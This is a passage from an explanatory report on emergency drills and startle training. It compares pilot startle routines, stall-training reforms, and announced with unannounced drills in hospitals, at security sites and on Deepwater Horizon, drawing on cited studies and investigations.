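Landman tested a similar checklist, COOL, with a proper comparison group. COOL stands for calm down, observe, outline (state the problem) and lead (make a plan). Twelve pilots learned the checklist and another 12 did not, but both groups heard the same talk about startle and surprise and practised in the simulator. Each pilot then flew four test scenarios alone.

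In one scenario, the left wing flap stayed up when the pilot lowered the flaps to land. The aircraft rolled and swung to one side. A good decision was to leave the flaps where they were or raise them again, because lowering them further would have made the landing very difficult. Across the trial, the COOL group made significantly better decisions than the other pilots, but the COOL group's immediate responses were significantly worse. Some COOL pilots began the checklist when they should have been flying the aircraft, even though the researchers had told them that flying came first.

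van Middelaar (2018), in *Startle and Surprise Intervention Training*, gives a slightly different account. Pilots with the checklist responded no better or worse to an initial disturbance, but in some scenarios they dealt better with a second one. This seems to be an analysis of the same trial, so it should not count as independent confirmation. In both accounts the benefit appears late, after the pilot has got through the first few seconds.

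Piras (2022), in *Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck*, shortened the routine to three steps to make it less distracting: aviate, breathe and check. "Aviate" came first so that pilots would not forget to fly. After sudden upsets, pilots used this ABC procedure more often than earlier pilots had used COOL in the same scenarios. However, the 13 pilots who learned it did not differ significantly from 12 others in flying performance, stress or mental effort. A trial of 25 people could miss a moderate benefit, so ABC may still help, but the trial does show that making a routine easier to use does not guarantee that it works.

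*Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial held during an airline's regular training. A video taught 38 pilots to look slowly from the side window, across the instruments, to the other pilot. Only seven (18.4 per cent) used the routine in the scenario that followed. Many of the 38 thought it unsuited to the scenario and to real flights. Landman's thesis notes that the COOL trial had explained and practised its method more thoroughly, so poor teaching may be as much to blame as a poor method.

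The largest body of experience comes from real flights. For *Recovery from startle and surprise* (2025), Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues surveyed 239 airline pilots about the Reset Method, a routine the pilots use at work. Pilots felt that it reduced stress and left them better prepared, but these opinions don't show whether anyone flew better. The survey does help explain why people abandon a routine they like. Pilots reported an urge to act quickly, and some found the method hard to fit into an emergency landing or a sudden upset. Vlaskamp and colleagues describe a "startle paradox", in which the techniques are hardest to apply in the situations where they would help most.

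The COOL results complicate that paradox, because the urge to act quickly is sometimes right. A pilot in a stall needs to lower the nose before doing breathing exercises. A routine probably suits failures that leave a minute to respond, such as the stuck flap, better than those that need an immediate response. Most software failures in offices leave at least a minute, although no trial here tested office workers.

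### An hour of extra training

The clearest improvement in marks came from a course that combined a startle routine with ordinary flying instruction. Gillen (2016), in *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect can Improve Pilot Reactions*, tested 40 two-pilot crews at an American airline. Twenty-one crews received a briefing and about an hour of simulator practice. They learned a memory aid to say aloud, how to judge the time available, and which nose angle, engine power and angle of bank would keep the aircraft safe in an unusual event. The other 19 received no extra training.

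Each crew then flew one of two scenarios. In one, the aircraft briefly lost its speed and altitude readings at 35,000 feet and a fire warning sounded. In the other, part of the landing gear failed to come down when fuel was running low. Gillen marked the crews from one to five, where three was the FAA's standard for airline pilots. Every crew eventually recovered, but trained crews averaged 3.71 and untrained crews 2.58.

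The untrained crews' marks are worrying because these pilots had just finished their airline's recurrent training, which certified them to the FAA standard. Crews who fall short in that training get instruction and try again. Gillen scored their first attempt at something they did not expect, and a first attempt is all that pilots get in a real failure. In a survey before the test, 35 of the 40 pilots who flew the scenarios agreed that they knew the proper nose angle and power settings, and none disagreed, but their answers did not predict how well they flew.

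The difference is much harder to attribute to the startle training itself. An extra hour of practice would probably help any crew, and the untrained crews didn't get an hour of other training. The briefing also taught the exact settings a pilot needs when the speed readings fail. Gillen marked every crew himself, so his expectations could have influenced the scores. The study is stronger evidence for extra training in general than for any particular kind.

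### What regulators ask for

European rules now require airlines to cover startle and surprise in three parts of pilot training, according to Masson (2026), in *Startle and Surprise Effect Management*, an article on EASA's website. These are:

- crew resource management, which covers teamwork and communication;
- upset prevention and recovery training, which includes stalls;
- evidence-based training, which is organised around the competencies pilots need.

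The rules require airlines to address the subject but largely let them choose the method. EASA presents NLR's routine as inspiration, not official guidance.

In the United States, the FAA introduced special requirements for upset training after fatal stall accidents in 2009, including simulator practice in recovering from a full stall. The documents that Landman cites as making startle and surprise a subject for pilot training include the FAA's 2015 circular on upset training and a 2013 manual on evidence-based training by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international aviation standards.

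Pilots' formal checks, by contrast, had to use standardised and therefore fairly predictable scenarios, at least for flying a particular type of aircraft, according to Landman's 2018 account of the rules. Airlines could prepare pilots for them in an equally predictable way. Standard scenarios let examiners hold every candidate to the same level. But an airline could meet a requirement to teach surprise and still certify its pilots only on events they expect.

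### Can a simulator keep surprising people?

Some trainers doubt that simulators can teach surprise at all. Pilots arrive expecting something to go wrong, and NLR concluded that this makes it almost impossible to reproduce the startle and surprise of a real event. One of its first volunteers expected extreme scenarios, was disappointed, and was the only pilot who did not feel better prepared afterwards. In response, NLR told later groups what would and would not happen, which made them more accepting of the course but must also have made it less surprising. Masson also argues that practising scenarios cannot by itself "inoculate" pilots, because real unexpected events are unpredictable by nature.

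This is a serious problem if trainers use surprise to accustom people to shock. Diarra and colleagues suggest that varied, unexpected scenarios might weaken the stronger startle reaction people have when they are already afraid. Landman's experiment gives this idea little support. When the airspeed indicator failed, both groups of pilots gave the same average startle rating. In the main test, the varied group's rating was lower, but not significantly.

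People do not need to be shocked to practise diagnosis. Landman's varied group knew that every practice run would contain a fault, and in half of the runs they knew which one, because the researchers had just explained it. In the other half, they did not know which fault to expect or how to deal with it, and that may have been enough to make them learn how the aircraft behaved. A drill announced a month ahead could withhold the same information.

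The evidence for varied practice is therefore stronger, although it comes from one small experiment. That experiment had a comparison group and measured whether pilots landed safely. The routines have reached far more pilots, and pilots mostly like them. But when researchers compared pilots who had learned a routine with pilots who had not, COOL improved decisions but made the first response somewhat worse, and ABC made no measurable difference. No study of either approach retested the pilots weeks later.

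Cost is another reason to start with variation. NLR estimated that an airline with 3,000 pilots would spend about €7.4 million developing a startle course and putting every pilot through it, mostly on simulator hours and pilots' time away from flying. Refresher training would then cost about €0.7 million a year. In Landman's experiment, varied practice took no more flying time than predictable practice, although it required 14 versions of the exercises instead of four.

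## How do announced drills become rehearsed routines?

An announced drill can turn into a routine without anyone deciding to make it easy. Organisers choose a quiet hour so the drill disrupts less work. They reuse a scenario because they already have the materials, and they give departments time to prepare because they want people to learn. Each choice is reasonable but removes a difficulty people would face in a real failure. Some organisations have even shown participants the scenario beforehand.

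### The same time every week

The crew of Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, held a fire drill every Sunday at 10:30 a.m. The rig exploded at about 9:50 p.m. on a Tuesday in April 2010, killing 11 people. Drilling staff who had to keep monitoring important systems did not take part in the drills, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011). The record of the last drill, two days before the explosion, shows that members of the fire team were reluctant to put on their protective hoods, which were hot and uncomfortable. The manager in charge of the rig added that the crew needed to treat drills as "the real deal".

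The investigators concluded that the repetitive drills "may have led to a degree of complacency". But even with better drills, the fire team would have had no water, because the explosions cut off power to the rig's electric fire pumps. The well also kept feeding the fire. The team quickly decided not to fight it, and the U.S. Coast Guard judged that decision reasonable.

The crew had never practised for a blowout that forced them to abandon the rig, and no rule required them to launch a liferaft during evacuation drills. After two lifeboats had left, the last 10 people tried to leave by liferaft. A shackle stopped the launching crane from swinging out until someone removed the pin. As the raft descended, a line still tied to the rig tipped it onto its side and threw the occupants about. Nobody aboard could find a knife to cut the line.

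A launch drill would probably have exposed the problem with the shackle and taught the crew to release the line, even if they had known about it a month ahead. This evidence suggests that the content of the drills mattered more than their timing. The investigators recommended changing both. They wanted the international code for such rigs to cover the type, frequency, extent and "randomness" of drills and how to evaluate them, and US rules to require practice in launching liferafts.

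### The stall that pilots expected

Repeating one scenario can do harm, because people may learn a response that works only in that scenario. In older American stall training, pilots caused the stall themselves by following precise steps, so they knew when the warning would come. They then applied maximum thrust immediately and tried to lose little or no height. Twin & Turbine, an aviation magazine, described this in 2020 as learning to "power out of a stall".

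To end a stall, a pilot has to reduce the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. That usually means lowering the nose, which normally makes the plane lose height. A pilot who is trying not to lose height has a reason to keep the nose up, which can prolong the stall or cause another one.

The old exercise largely hid this conflict. The pilots were alert, had slowed the aircraft on purpose and reacted to the first warning, before the wing had fully stalled, so adding thrust could be enough to recover. A real stall may begin at high altitude, where the engines have less thrust to spare and the aircraft can lose several thousand feet during recovery. It may also begin with the autopilot on, and the nose can pitch up abruptly when the autopilot disconnects.

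Scoring made the problem worse. The test standard for airline pilots called for "minimal loss of altitude", and the FAA meant examiners to allow for the aircraft's weight, height, angle of bank and other conditions. The FAA's *Possible Misinterpretation of the Practical Test Standards (PTS) Language* (2010) warned that some training programmes wrongly stressed holding altitude or set a fixed limit, in feet, on how much a pilot could lose. A fixed limit is easy to mark, but pilots could then lose marks for lowering the nose far enough to recover.

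In *Stall and Stick Pusher Training* (2012), the FAA replaced set stall entries with realistic scenarios and told examiners to stop judging recoveries by the height lost. It also warned that some pilots might need to "unlearn" what they had practised. In *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2015), the FAA told pilots to adjust thrust only after reducing the angle of attack and controlling the roll.

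Examiners now assess whether the pilot recognises the approaching stall promptly, follows the procedure and stays within the aircraft's limits. The FAA based these changes on reviews of accidents and a survey of training programmes, but this evidence cannot show how many accidents the old training caused.

The new guidance still includes predictable drills. The FAA wants pilots to master the recovery in isolation before they meet it in a realistic scenario, which instructors should not normally announce. One example is training with the stick pusher, a device on some aircraft that pushes the controls forward to lower the nose. Most instructors report that pilots usually resist it the first time, regardless of what they learned in the classroom, so the FAA wants them to repeat the exercise until they let the device lower the nose. Surprise is unnecessary for this practice and might interfere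 with it.

The formal check has remained predictable too. The 2012 guidance allowed examiners to use either a realistic scenario or an isolated manoeuvre, but the 2015 guidance recommends the isolated manoeuvre and tells examiners not to use surprise.

### Four months to get ready

Johns Hopkins Medicine, a hospital group based in Baltimore, gave participants more than four months to prepare for a drill called Operation Unplugged. In the scenario, the IT department noticed suspicious activity and cut all internet connections. More than 40 command centres opened across six hospitals and other parts of the group, with 600 active participants and 30 evaluators and controllers, according to the group's *Operation Unplugged Reveals Strengths, Opportunities in Event of IT Outage*.

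Participants used the time to think through their backup plans. They printed phone and fax numbers, backed up patient records, and decided how and when to use each paging and alert system. In a real cyberattack, a department would have only the copies it had already made, so the drill could not show how the group would cope with an attack on an ordinary day. The published account also includes no measure of how quickly or accurately people worked.

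The exercise still revealed problems. Participants at Sibley Memorial Hospital struggled with nurse staffing, surgical scheduling and reaching doctors, and recommended compiling a list of every doctor's mobile number. At Howard County General Hospital, where organisers added unexpected events, the command team found gaps in communication. Managers of the group's community practices had to decide whether they could safely see patients on a third day without electronic records, as test results piled up where doctors could not view them. Staff at another hospital realised they needed a plan for the extra staffing and long recovery such an outage would require.

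Problems like these in an announced drill are strong evidence of a weakness, because a hospital that has trouble reaching its doctors after four months of preparation would probably have at least as much trouble without that preparation. A good result is weak evidence of readiness, since the hospital may have managed smoothly only because it had prepared.

The preparation was useful in itself, since a printed phone list will help in a real outage as long as someone keeps it up to date. Advance notice also made the drill easier to run, because organisers could hardly have pulled 600 people away from their work at six hospitals on the same day without it.

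Shorter exercises can be part of an organisation's normal calendar. *Electronic health record downtime responses* (Bulson and Brower, 2024) describes a health system in the US Midwest where staff practise part of the procedure for working without electronic records every quarter, before scheduled upgrades. The timing is sensible because staff are about to need the skill and new employees do not wait long for a first attempt. The health system collected data over a year to identify what staff needed to learn and how to adjust the exercises. The paper also describes steps to improve how staff handle future outages, which suggests that the exercises exposed some gaps.

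Planned outages cannot show how staff would cope with a sudden or long failure. Outages for scheduled upgrades can be very mild. *Epic/oneChart Hyperdrive is coming on June 11*, a notice from the Michigan health system Corewell Health East, warned staff that records would be unavailable for up to 30 minutes from 5 a.m. on a Sunday. Good performance in one part of the procedure also does not show how staff would manage the parts they did not practise.

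Planned downtime lets staff prepare until the last moment. Before a planned upgrade, Northern Light Health (2026), a hospital group in Maine, sent a notice telling each unit to print its own records, such as the list of medicines to give each patient. It also suggested extra printouts for patients whose doctors had entered new orders after 10 p.m. Even then, patients admitted in the last 15 minutes might be missing from the backup viewer. These steps are sensible for a planned upgrade, but in a sudden failure nobody would have printed that evening's orders. Staff who have worked only from fresh printouts have not practised finding out which orders are missing.

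### A stronger team than usual

Advance notice also lets managers choose who takes part. The best-documented cases come from security exercises, in which guards defend a site against mock attackers. Government inspectors have examined these exercises closely, although they don't test how people work without computers.

At the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which makes parts for nuclear weapons, guards faced four mock attacks in June 2003. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two. They won all four, which made the site manager suspicious. The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reported that two members of the guard force had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both said this had not affected their actions, but the inspectors concluded that nobody should rely on the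 results.

The inspectors then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, and several described improper help going back to the mid-1980s. Managers had reportedly replaced less prepared guards with the best ones. They had also reportedly armed relief staff and kept them on standby, which could add six or seven defenders to a normal shift. Some guards had reportedly smeared mud or Vaseline over the sensors that registered simulated gunshots.

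The inspectors found this testimony credible but had no documents to support it, and two employees named by witnesses denied leaking information. The claim about extra staff is better supported, because an official at Wackenhut, the security contractor, had acknowledged using standby guards in past tests. The contractor's remedy was to record where everyone was at a given moment and start the exercise with those people in those places. A hospital could similarly finalize its staff rota before announcing the date of a drill.

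In 2003 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found the same problem at commercial nuclear power plants, where more people defended the plant during exercises than on a normal day. In 2006 GAO found that the exercises had improved, but that a leak about one planned mock attack might still have helped the guards.

Giving plants some notice was reasonable, because an exercise requires one set of guards to take part, another to protect the site, and people to control the event. The NRC, the US regulator of nuclear power plants, cited both this need for planning and safety. Hospitals face a similar difficulty, because someone has to look after the real patients. Extra staff can do this without distorting the result, as long as they don't also help with the simulated emergency.

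### Counting drills instead of measuring them

A realistic drill can still reveal little if the organisers record only that it took place or that everyone finished it. In an extreme case, the US Energy Department's inspector general found that examiners had given the energy secretary's guards advance notice of tests in 2011 and 2012 and drilled them on the correct answers, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation. The guards also automatically passed sections they had not completed.

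Hospitals can have a milder version of this problem. *Ready When the Lights Go Out* (Cheung and Olson, 2025) describes how Children's Hospital Los Angeles set a goal of holding a drill in at least one patient care area by June 2024. Staff ran small unannounced drills in one ward and two clinics, valued the practice, and asked for more. But a hospital could meet a goal like this even if every drill went badly.

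The hospital audited the computers it kept for outages and found problems with every one, including patient lists that did not update and machines that could not connect to a printer. It introduced standard instructions, training and weekly checks of the computers. To judge whether the project had worked, it repeated a survey that asked staff whether they knew where to find what they needed and felt prepared. The survey can help identify staff who feel lost, but a nurse who feels prepared may still be unable to get a patient list if the computer is broken.

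National guidance for American hospitals has a similar weakness. The federal health technology office, ONC, publishes the SAFER guides, which hospitals use to assess the safety of their own electronic records. *Contingency Planning* (2024), one of these guides, recommends that hospitals train and test staff on working through an outage, and suggests an unannounced drill at least once a year. ONC labels the training and testing "required", a label it uses for practices that rest on a federal rule or similar condition. But it also states that the guides are not for legal compliance, so the guide itself does not oblige a hospital to hold the drill.

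Hospitals score themselves by how much of ONC's guidance they follow, and 91 per cent or more counts as full implementation. The guidance specifies enough paper forms for at least eight hours, backup power that lasts at least 10 minutes until the generator takes over, and two days of generator fuel. It does not specify how soon a ward should be working on paper or how many medication orders may be lost.

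ONC expects training to ensure that each employee knows what to do, so a conscientious hospital might lower its score after a bad drill. But another hospital could lose track of half its orders during the yearly drill and still give itself the top score for having tested its staff.

### Who wants a good result?

People who run a drill often have a reason to want it to go well. At Y-12, Wackenhut both supplied the guards and helped plan the tests, and its fee depended partly on how the government rated its performance. The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General did not show that money caused the leaks, but it recommended that the department consider whether one company should do both jobs, and that officials take the findings into account when setting the fee.

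The pressure can be much milder than that. The director of Operation Unplugged called the drill a "tremendous success" before the detailed report came out. Nothing suggests that he hid any problems, and the article that quotes him lists several. But the article doesn't mention any standard the drill could have failed to meet, so readers can't tell what he meant by success.

The manager at Y-12 became suspicious because he or she had a prediction to compare with the result. Any organisation can do the same by writing down, before a drill, how long it expects the manual fallback to last and where it expects trouble. If the drill goes better than expected, someone has a reason to ask whether the participants knew too much in advance.

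### Plans that reassure

Organisations may also accept an easy drill because they need to look ready. The sociologist Lee Clarke made a similar argument about written plans in *Mission Improbable* (Clarke, 1999). The public and regulators expect an organisation to have a plan for a disaster it could cause or face, even when nobody has experienced one like it. Managers and experts therefore write a plan, even if nobody could carry it out. Clarke called these plans "fantasy documents" and argued that they serve to persuade people that experts have the danger under control.

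One of his examples is the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which set out who would replace whom if staff died. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, recounts how members of Congress asked who would be left to write or read letters.

Planners make fantasy documents plausible by treating an unfamiliar disaster as if it were a familiar one. Electricity companies, for instance, regularly deal with storms, and they based their plans for nuclear accidents on what had worked after natural disasters. A hospital would make the same mistake if it took coping with a half-hour upgrade on a Sunday morning as proof that it could work for weeks without records after a cyberattack. No one has to be dishonest for this to happen. Clarke traced fantasy documents to conflicts among companies, regulators, courts, local governments and protest groups, and did not think powerful managers simply invented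 them.

Guillén found Clarke's book convincing but unclear on whether fantasy documents do harm. Clarke sometimes seems to treat them as having no effect on how an organisation works, but elsewhere he argues that they make people less vigilant and less likely to learn. Guillén suspected that they do harm but wanted better support for the claim.

There is some evidence that drills can do harm by giving false reassurance, though the investigators' cautious finding about complacency on Deepwater Horizon supports this only weakly. Y-12 is a stronger example because the June 2003 test was meant to provide realistic data for the site's security plan. If the manager had accepted the defenders' four victories, planners could have relied on defences that the simulations had predicted would fail. But both cases came to light after something had visibly gone wrong, so they cannot show how often drills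 give false reassurance.

Other drills are evidence against applying Clarke's argument too widely. Clarke also discussed disasters in which realistic planning had reduced the harm, and a drill can expose an unrealistic plan when rereading it may not. Operation Unplugged reassured the group's leaders, but it also gave Sibley's staff a specific list to compile.

Outages in 2021 and 2022 showed Children's Hospital Los Angeles that its fallback relied on other computer systems that might fail too, and that paper copies of the doctors' on-call schedule were not readily available. The hospital wrote a new plan, held drills, audited its backup computers and began checking them every week. According to Cheung and Olson, it then planned to assess whether the weekly checks were working.

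## What do unannounced drills reveal, and what do they cost?

Unannounced drills can show whether an alarm reaches the right people, whether they find the emergency and whether anyone takes charge. A team that has gathered in advance skips these steps. Hospitals have run many such drills, usually mock cardiac arrests in which organisers put a mannequin in a bed and let staff call for help. The drills have exposed faults that could kill a patient. They also take staff away from real patients and distress some of the people involved. Organisers often have to cancel them because a ward is too busy.

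Two studies have directly compared announced and unannounced drills, and neither found that the unannounced ones exposed more faults or taught people more. Both studies were small, though, and neither measured how quickly or how well a team responds to an unexpected call.

### The same department, with and without notice

Truchot, Raymond-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *IN SITU*, compared 13 announced and five unannounced simulations at a trauma centre in Quebec City, where the emergency department receives about 67,000 visits a year. They ran the sessions between March and October 2021 in the department's resuscitation area, with its normal equipment. Each case involved a severe injury or a cardiac arrest. Volunteers came in before their shifts for the announced sessions, while the department's usual warning system summoned staff already at work for the unannounced ones. At every session,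 one researcher looked for latent safety threats.

| | Announced | Unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions planned | 17 | 9 |
| Sessions cancelled | 4 | 4 |
| Latent safety threats per session | 1.07 | 1.0 |
| Average number of patients leaving unseen in the six hours before | 0.77 | 3.8 |
| Average number of patients leaving unseen in the six hours after | 4.38 | 8.4 |
| Starting times | 6:45 to 8 a.m., except for one session at 2:45 p.m. | 9:30 a.m. to 2:30 p.m. |

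Truchot and colleagues concluded that both kinds of drill were safe and practical, but that announced drills might suit emergency departments better. In 13 interviews, staff tended to prefer notice because it put them in the right frame of mind and left time for a proper discussion afterwards. After an unannounced drill, they had to hurry back to their patients. One nurse said that some colleagues walked away as soon as they saw a mannequin, in protest against their working conditions.

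The equal number of threats is weak evidence that surprise adds nothing. Five threats in five sessions is consistent with a true average of about 0.3 to 2.3 per session, even if the threats occurred independently. A simple count also treats a missing drug the same as a doctor who never arrives. Eight of the 14 threats in the announced sessions were equipment problems, which a team can find whether or not it expected the drill.

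The average for patients who left unseen was 8.4 after the unannounced drills and 4.38 after the announced ones, a statistically significant difference. But more patients were already leaving before the unannounced drills began. The increases were much closer, at 4.6 around the unannounced drills and 3.6 around the announced ones. Time of day could explain a good part of the difference, because the hours before a 7 a.m. drill are mostly night and the hours before a noon drill are not. Waiting times also show how misleading these comparisons can be, because at face value they would suggest that announced drills are more disruptive. Patients who could walk waited 1.6 hours before the announced drills and 2.7 hours after them, while waits did not change significantly around the unannounced ones.

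During the pandemic, infection rules caused all four cancellations of announced sessions. Two unannounced sessions were cancelled because exhausted nurses refused to take part, and two because the department had no nurses to spare. Truchot and colleagues had planned eight sessions of each kind, but changed the plan because resistance to the surprise drills was so strong. Infection rules have since eased, but a shortage of nurses can still stop a surprise drill.

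The study's announced drills also used volunteers who had protected time, whereas for the surprise drills the organisers pulled people off a shift. Staff who said they preferred announced drills may therefore have preferred the protected time. A hospital could test this by announcing a drill during a shift, or by bringing in cover so that participants in a surprise drill could stay for the discussion.

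### What a team misses when it is already in the room

Cardiac arrest is a good case for testing how staff respond to an unexpected call, because a few minutes' delay can be fatal. *In-situ simulations to detect patient safety threats during in-hospital cardiac arrest* (Stærk, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2023) analysed 36 unannounced drills at four Danish hospitals, held on day and night shifts and at weekends. A nurse manager assigned a room that day, and nobody else on the staff knew where or when the drill would happen or what it would involve. Each drill began when someone pressed the ordinary patient call button. The nurse or assistant who answered found a mannequin, heard a short case history and had to respond using the ward's own phones, trolleys and defibrillators.

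The drills exposed 30 system errors, or 0.8 per drill, and 25 of these directly affected treatment. Seventeen concerned summoning the team or getting it to the bedside. For instance, emergency calls failed to reach some phones, and once a lift that should have given the team priority went down when they had directed it up. Stærk and colleagues left out mistakes in the treatment itself, and the instructors did not ask about system faults unless staff raised them, so the drills may well have missed some.

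*Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation to identify and mitigate latent safety* (Bentley, Meshel and colleagues, 2022) reports on 74 unannounced drills over two years at one hospital in New York. The drills revealed 106 different safety threats, including 41 in how the hospital organised its response. The most common of these were a failure to assign roles, recorded 27 times, and the lack of an identifiable leader, recorded 15 times.

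The table brings together faults from the two studies that an announced session would probably have hidden.

| Step | What went wrong | How notice would hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the alarm | In New York, a bedside button labelled "Code Blue" rang the nurses' station instead of the cardiac arrest team. | The team is already there, so nobody has to press the button. |
| Reaching the team | In Denmark, one call did not get through to the anaesthetist or the orderly. | Both already know that they should come. |
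| Finding the room | In Denmark, a call gave the wrong location and the team went there. | The organisers have told everyone where to go. |
| Who arrives | In New York, some team members failed to come, while at other times too many people crowded the room. | The organisers have picked a complete team of the right size. |
| Who leads | In New York, people arrived one by one, and sometimes nobody took charge. | Participants can introduce themselves and agree on roles beforehand. |

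For finding some of these faults, a live call matters more than surprise. A technician could test every bedside alarm and lift on a published schedule, and hospitals should probably do that anyway, since it is cheaper than a drill and covers every room. But those tests would not show whether the anaesthetist is carrying a phone, or whether a doctor who has never visited the psychiatric ward can get through its locked door.

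Even the New York drills tested this only some of the time. Twenty-three of them took place in the adult emergency department, where staff form their own resuscitation team, so nobody has to cross the hospital to find the patient. The endoscopy suite, the heart catheter laboratory and the lobby, where the team would have had more trouble, had one drill each.

Surprise drills also turn up equipment problems that paperwork doesn't show. One emergency cart in New York had no breathing tubes, although someone had signed a checklist confirming that they were there. In another drill, a nurse fetched a kit for putting a needle into bone, and the doctor found that it held only child-sized needles. The simulation team had the kit restocked, and later that day staff on the unit used it on a real patient whose heart had stopped. An inspection or an announced drill could also have found the problem,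 provided someone opened the kit.

Walker, Sevdalis and colleagues describe similar experience in London in *Unannounced in situ simulations* (2012). Mock cardiac arrests there revealed problems that might have harmed or killed a real patient. They found the drills particularly useful for staff who seldom see a cardiac arrest, such as those in radiology.

None of these three studies included announced drills for comparison, so they can't show how many of the faults would have stayed hidden with advance notice. They also can't be ranked against the Quebec study by the number of threats per session, because Bentley and colleagues counted each different threat once and included gaps in skill, whereas Stærk and colleagues counted every system error and left skill out.

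Other evidence also suggests that advance notice makes drill results look too good. *GENESISS 2* (Evans, Woodruff and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 69 papers on hospital simulation, including some on American drills that timed how fast teams could perform an emergency caesarean. The researchers who ran those drills warned that their times were probably shorter than they would be in a real emergency, because the teams were highly skilled, the drills took place in the daytime with everyone close by and no worried relatives in the room, and the participants knew that the drill was about to begin.

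### Whether people learn more, and how they feel about it

Freund, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *Unannounced vs announced in situ simulation of emergency teams*, found no clear evidence that surprise made drills more stressful or that people learned less from them. They scheduled one unannounced and one announced drill on each of eight days in a Danish emergency department, and completed 11 of the 16. Of the people in unannounced drills, 57 per cent rated their learning as good or very good, compared with 66 per cent in announced drills, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four per cent found the unannounced drills stressful or unpleasant, compared with 24 per cent for the announced ones, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

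One possible reason is that the unannounced drills were not much of a surprise. Truchot and colleagues point out that anyone who saw an announced drill in the morning could expect an unannounced one in the afternoon. The study also relied on people's own estimates of how much they had learned, which are a poor guide to what they can do.

Sørensen, Lottrup and colleagues (2014), in *Unannounced in situ simulation of obstetric emergencies*, surveyed staff at a Danish maternity department before and after it introduced surprise drills. The share who thought the drills were a good idea rose from 70 to 89 per cent. However, 26 per cent had expected to find them stressful and unpleasant, and 33 per cent said afterwards that they did. A quarter of the midwives were anxious about the drills but none of the obstetricians were, so a manager who asked only the obstetricians would not have learned of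 this. The organisers selected only 23 people to take part, so most of the 153 who answered the second survey were probably judging drills they had not been in.

Staff can evidently both approve of surprise drills and dislike them. The same department had told everyone that drills would take place within a certain period, and a third still found them unpleasant.

### A surprise with a form to fill in

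Most hospital exercises for computer failure are announced, often because they coincide with planned upgrades. But the four outpatient surgery centres of BayCare, a Florida health system, hold an unannounced drill every year for the loss of their information systems, according to Becker's ASC's *Patient Safety Tool*, a trade-press article. The centres record the result on a one-page yes-or-no form, with space for a plan to fix any problems.

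A drill can use the same form every time and still be a surprise, because staff can know what the organisers will check without knowing when. A fixed form also makes one year's drill comparable with the next. BayCare fills in the same form after real failures of software, computer access or telephones, so it can see whether its drills predict what happens in an outage. If a centre answered "yes" throughout the drill and "no" several times in a real outage a month later, the drill was too easy. Few of the organisations in the earlier examples had a way to check their drills against real outages.

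A yes-or-no answer on the form can record that staff found the paper charts, but not that it took them 40 minutes, unless the question sets a time limit. The article gives no results, so it is evidence that a small organisation can hold surprise drills routinely, but it doesn't show that BayCare's centres cope well without their computers.

### When people believe the drill

On 21 December 2022, someone at the front desk of the Hawthorn Center, a state-run psychiatric hospital for children near Detroit, announced over the speakers that two armed men were inside. It was a drill, but nobody had told the staff or the children. People hid under desks, barricaded doors, messaged their families and called emergency services, Insurance Journal (2024) reported. Some of the police who responded did not know it was a drill either, according to lawsuits described in Michigan Public's *Parents and employees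 sue after surprise active-shooter drill at MI youth psychiatric* (2023). In October 2024 a judge approved a $13 million settlement.

The state's health department usually warned its employees and the local police before such drills, according to Security Management's *Legal Report* (2024), but this time it did not. The drill frightened people and also put them at risk, because officers who expect gunmen may endanger the people inside, and emergency lines busy with a false alarm are less available for real emergencies.

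Mayo Clinic's *The hows and whys of active shooter exercises* collects advice for avoiding this. Organisers should make sure everyone knows it is an exercise, warn patients and visitors with signs or announcements, and let staff opt out. Those rules suit a drill about violence, because people can be traumatised if they believe the attack is real. But following the first rule in a cardiac arrest drill would make it impossible to test most of what the Danish and New York drills tested, because the team has to think the call is genuine.

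These drills differ in what people believe and for how long. A resuscitation team running to a mock arrest believes that a stranger needs help, which is its normal work, for the few minutes until it sees the mannequin. The people at the Hawthorn Center thought they were about to die, and nothing in the building could show them otherwise. Bystanders need protection even during a mock arrest. LITFL's *In Situ Simulation*, a practical guide for clinicians, recommends telling nearby patients about a simulation so that they do not think someone is dying in the next bed.

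Losing a computer system or an AI tool frightens people far less than a gunman does. An organisation can keep the date and the fault secret beforehand and still tell staff that it is a drill as soon as it starts. This only leaves untested whether they would take steps with serious downsides in a real failure.

### Consent, blame and trust

Staff cannot consent to a particular surprise drill in advance, but organisers can tell them that surprise drills will happen. The Danish hospitals gave written information to everyone who might be involved in a drill and told them to act as they would in real life. In New York, staff received monthly emails explaining that drills would happen across the hospital, that participation was voluntary and that the organisers would film them. *Stroke Code From EMS to Thrombectomy*, a report on surprise drills for stroke care, describes emailing all potential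 participants at the start of each month for three months. The emails went to more than just the people on the rota for a drill, so that a last-minute shift change would not leave anyone uninformed.

Telling staff that a drill will come within three months makes it only slightly less realistic. They may check the emergency cart, which is a real improvement, but they cannot stay on alert for the whole period. In Quebec, staff did not know that unannounced drills were possible. Truchot and colleagues present that as a strength, because the surprise was genuine. It may also have contributed to the hostility, though the nurses had many other grievances, including a lunch break that management had cut from an hour to 45 minutes.

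A surprise drill is meant to test whoever is on duty, and letting people opt out makes that harder. If the least confident nurse on a ward declines, the drill will make the ward look better prepared than it is. Organisers can at least record how many people declined, without recording who.

Blame is a more persistent worry, since a surprise drill can expose someone's mistake in front of colleagues. In *Uncovering success stories* (Baril, Caners and colleagues, 2025), an organiser at a Canadian emergency department describes telling participants each time that "we're not here to judge you, we're here to test our system". Bentley and colleagues gave a similar assurance and asked for confidentiality. But 36 of the 106 threats they found were gaps in technical skill, such as not knowing how to work the defibrillator, and they reported many of these to department heads and training directors.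 The assurance holds only if those reports describe the gap without naming the person. The hospital responded by teaching everyone to use the defibrillator after every drill, however well the team had done, so that nobody could take the lesson as a punishment.

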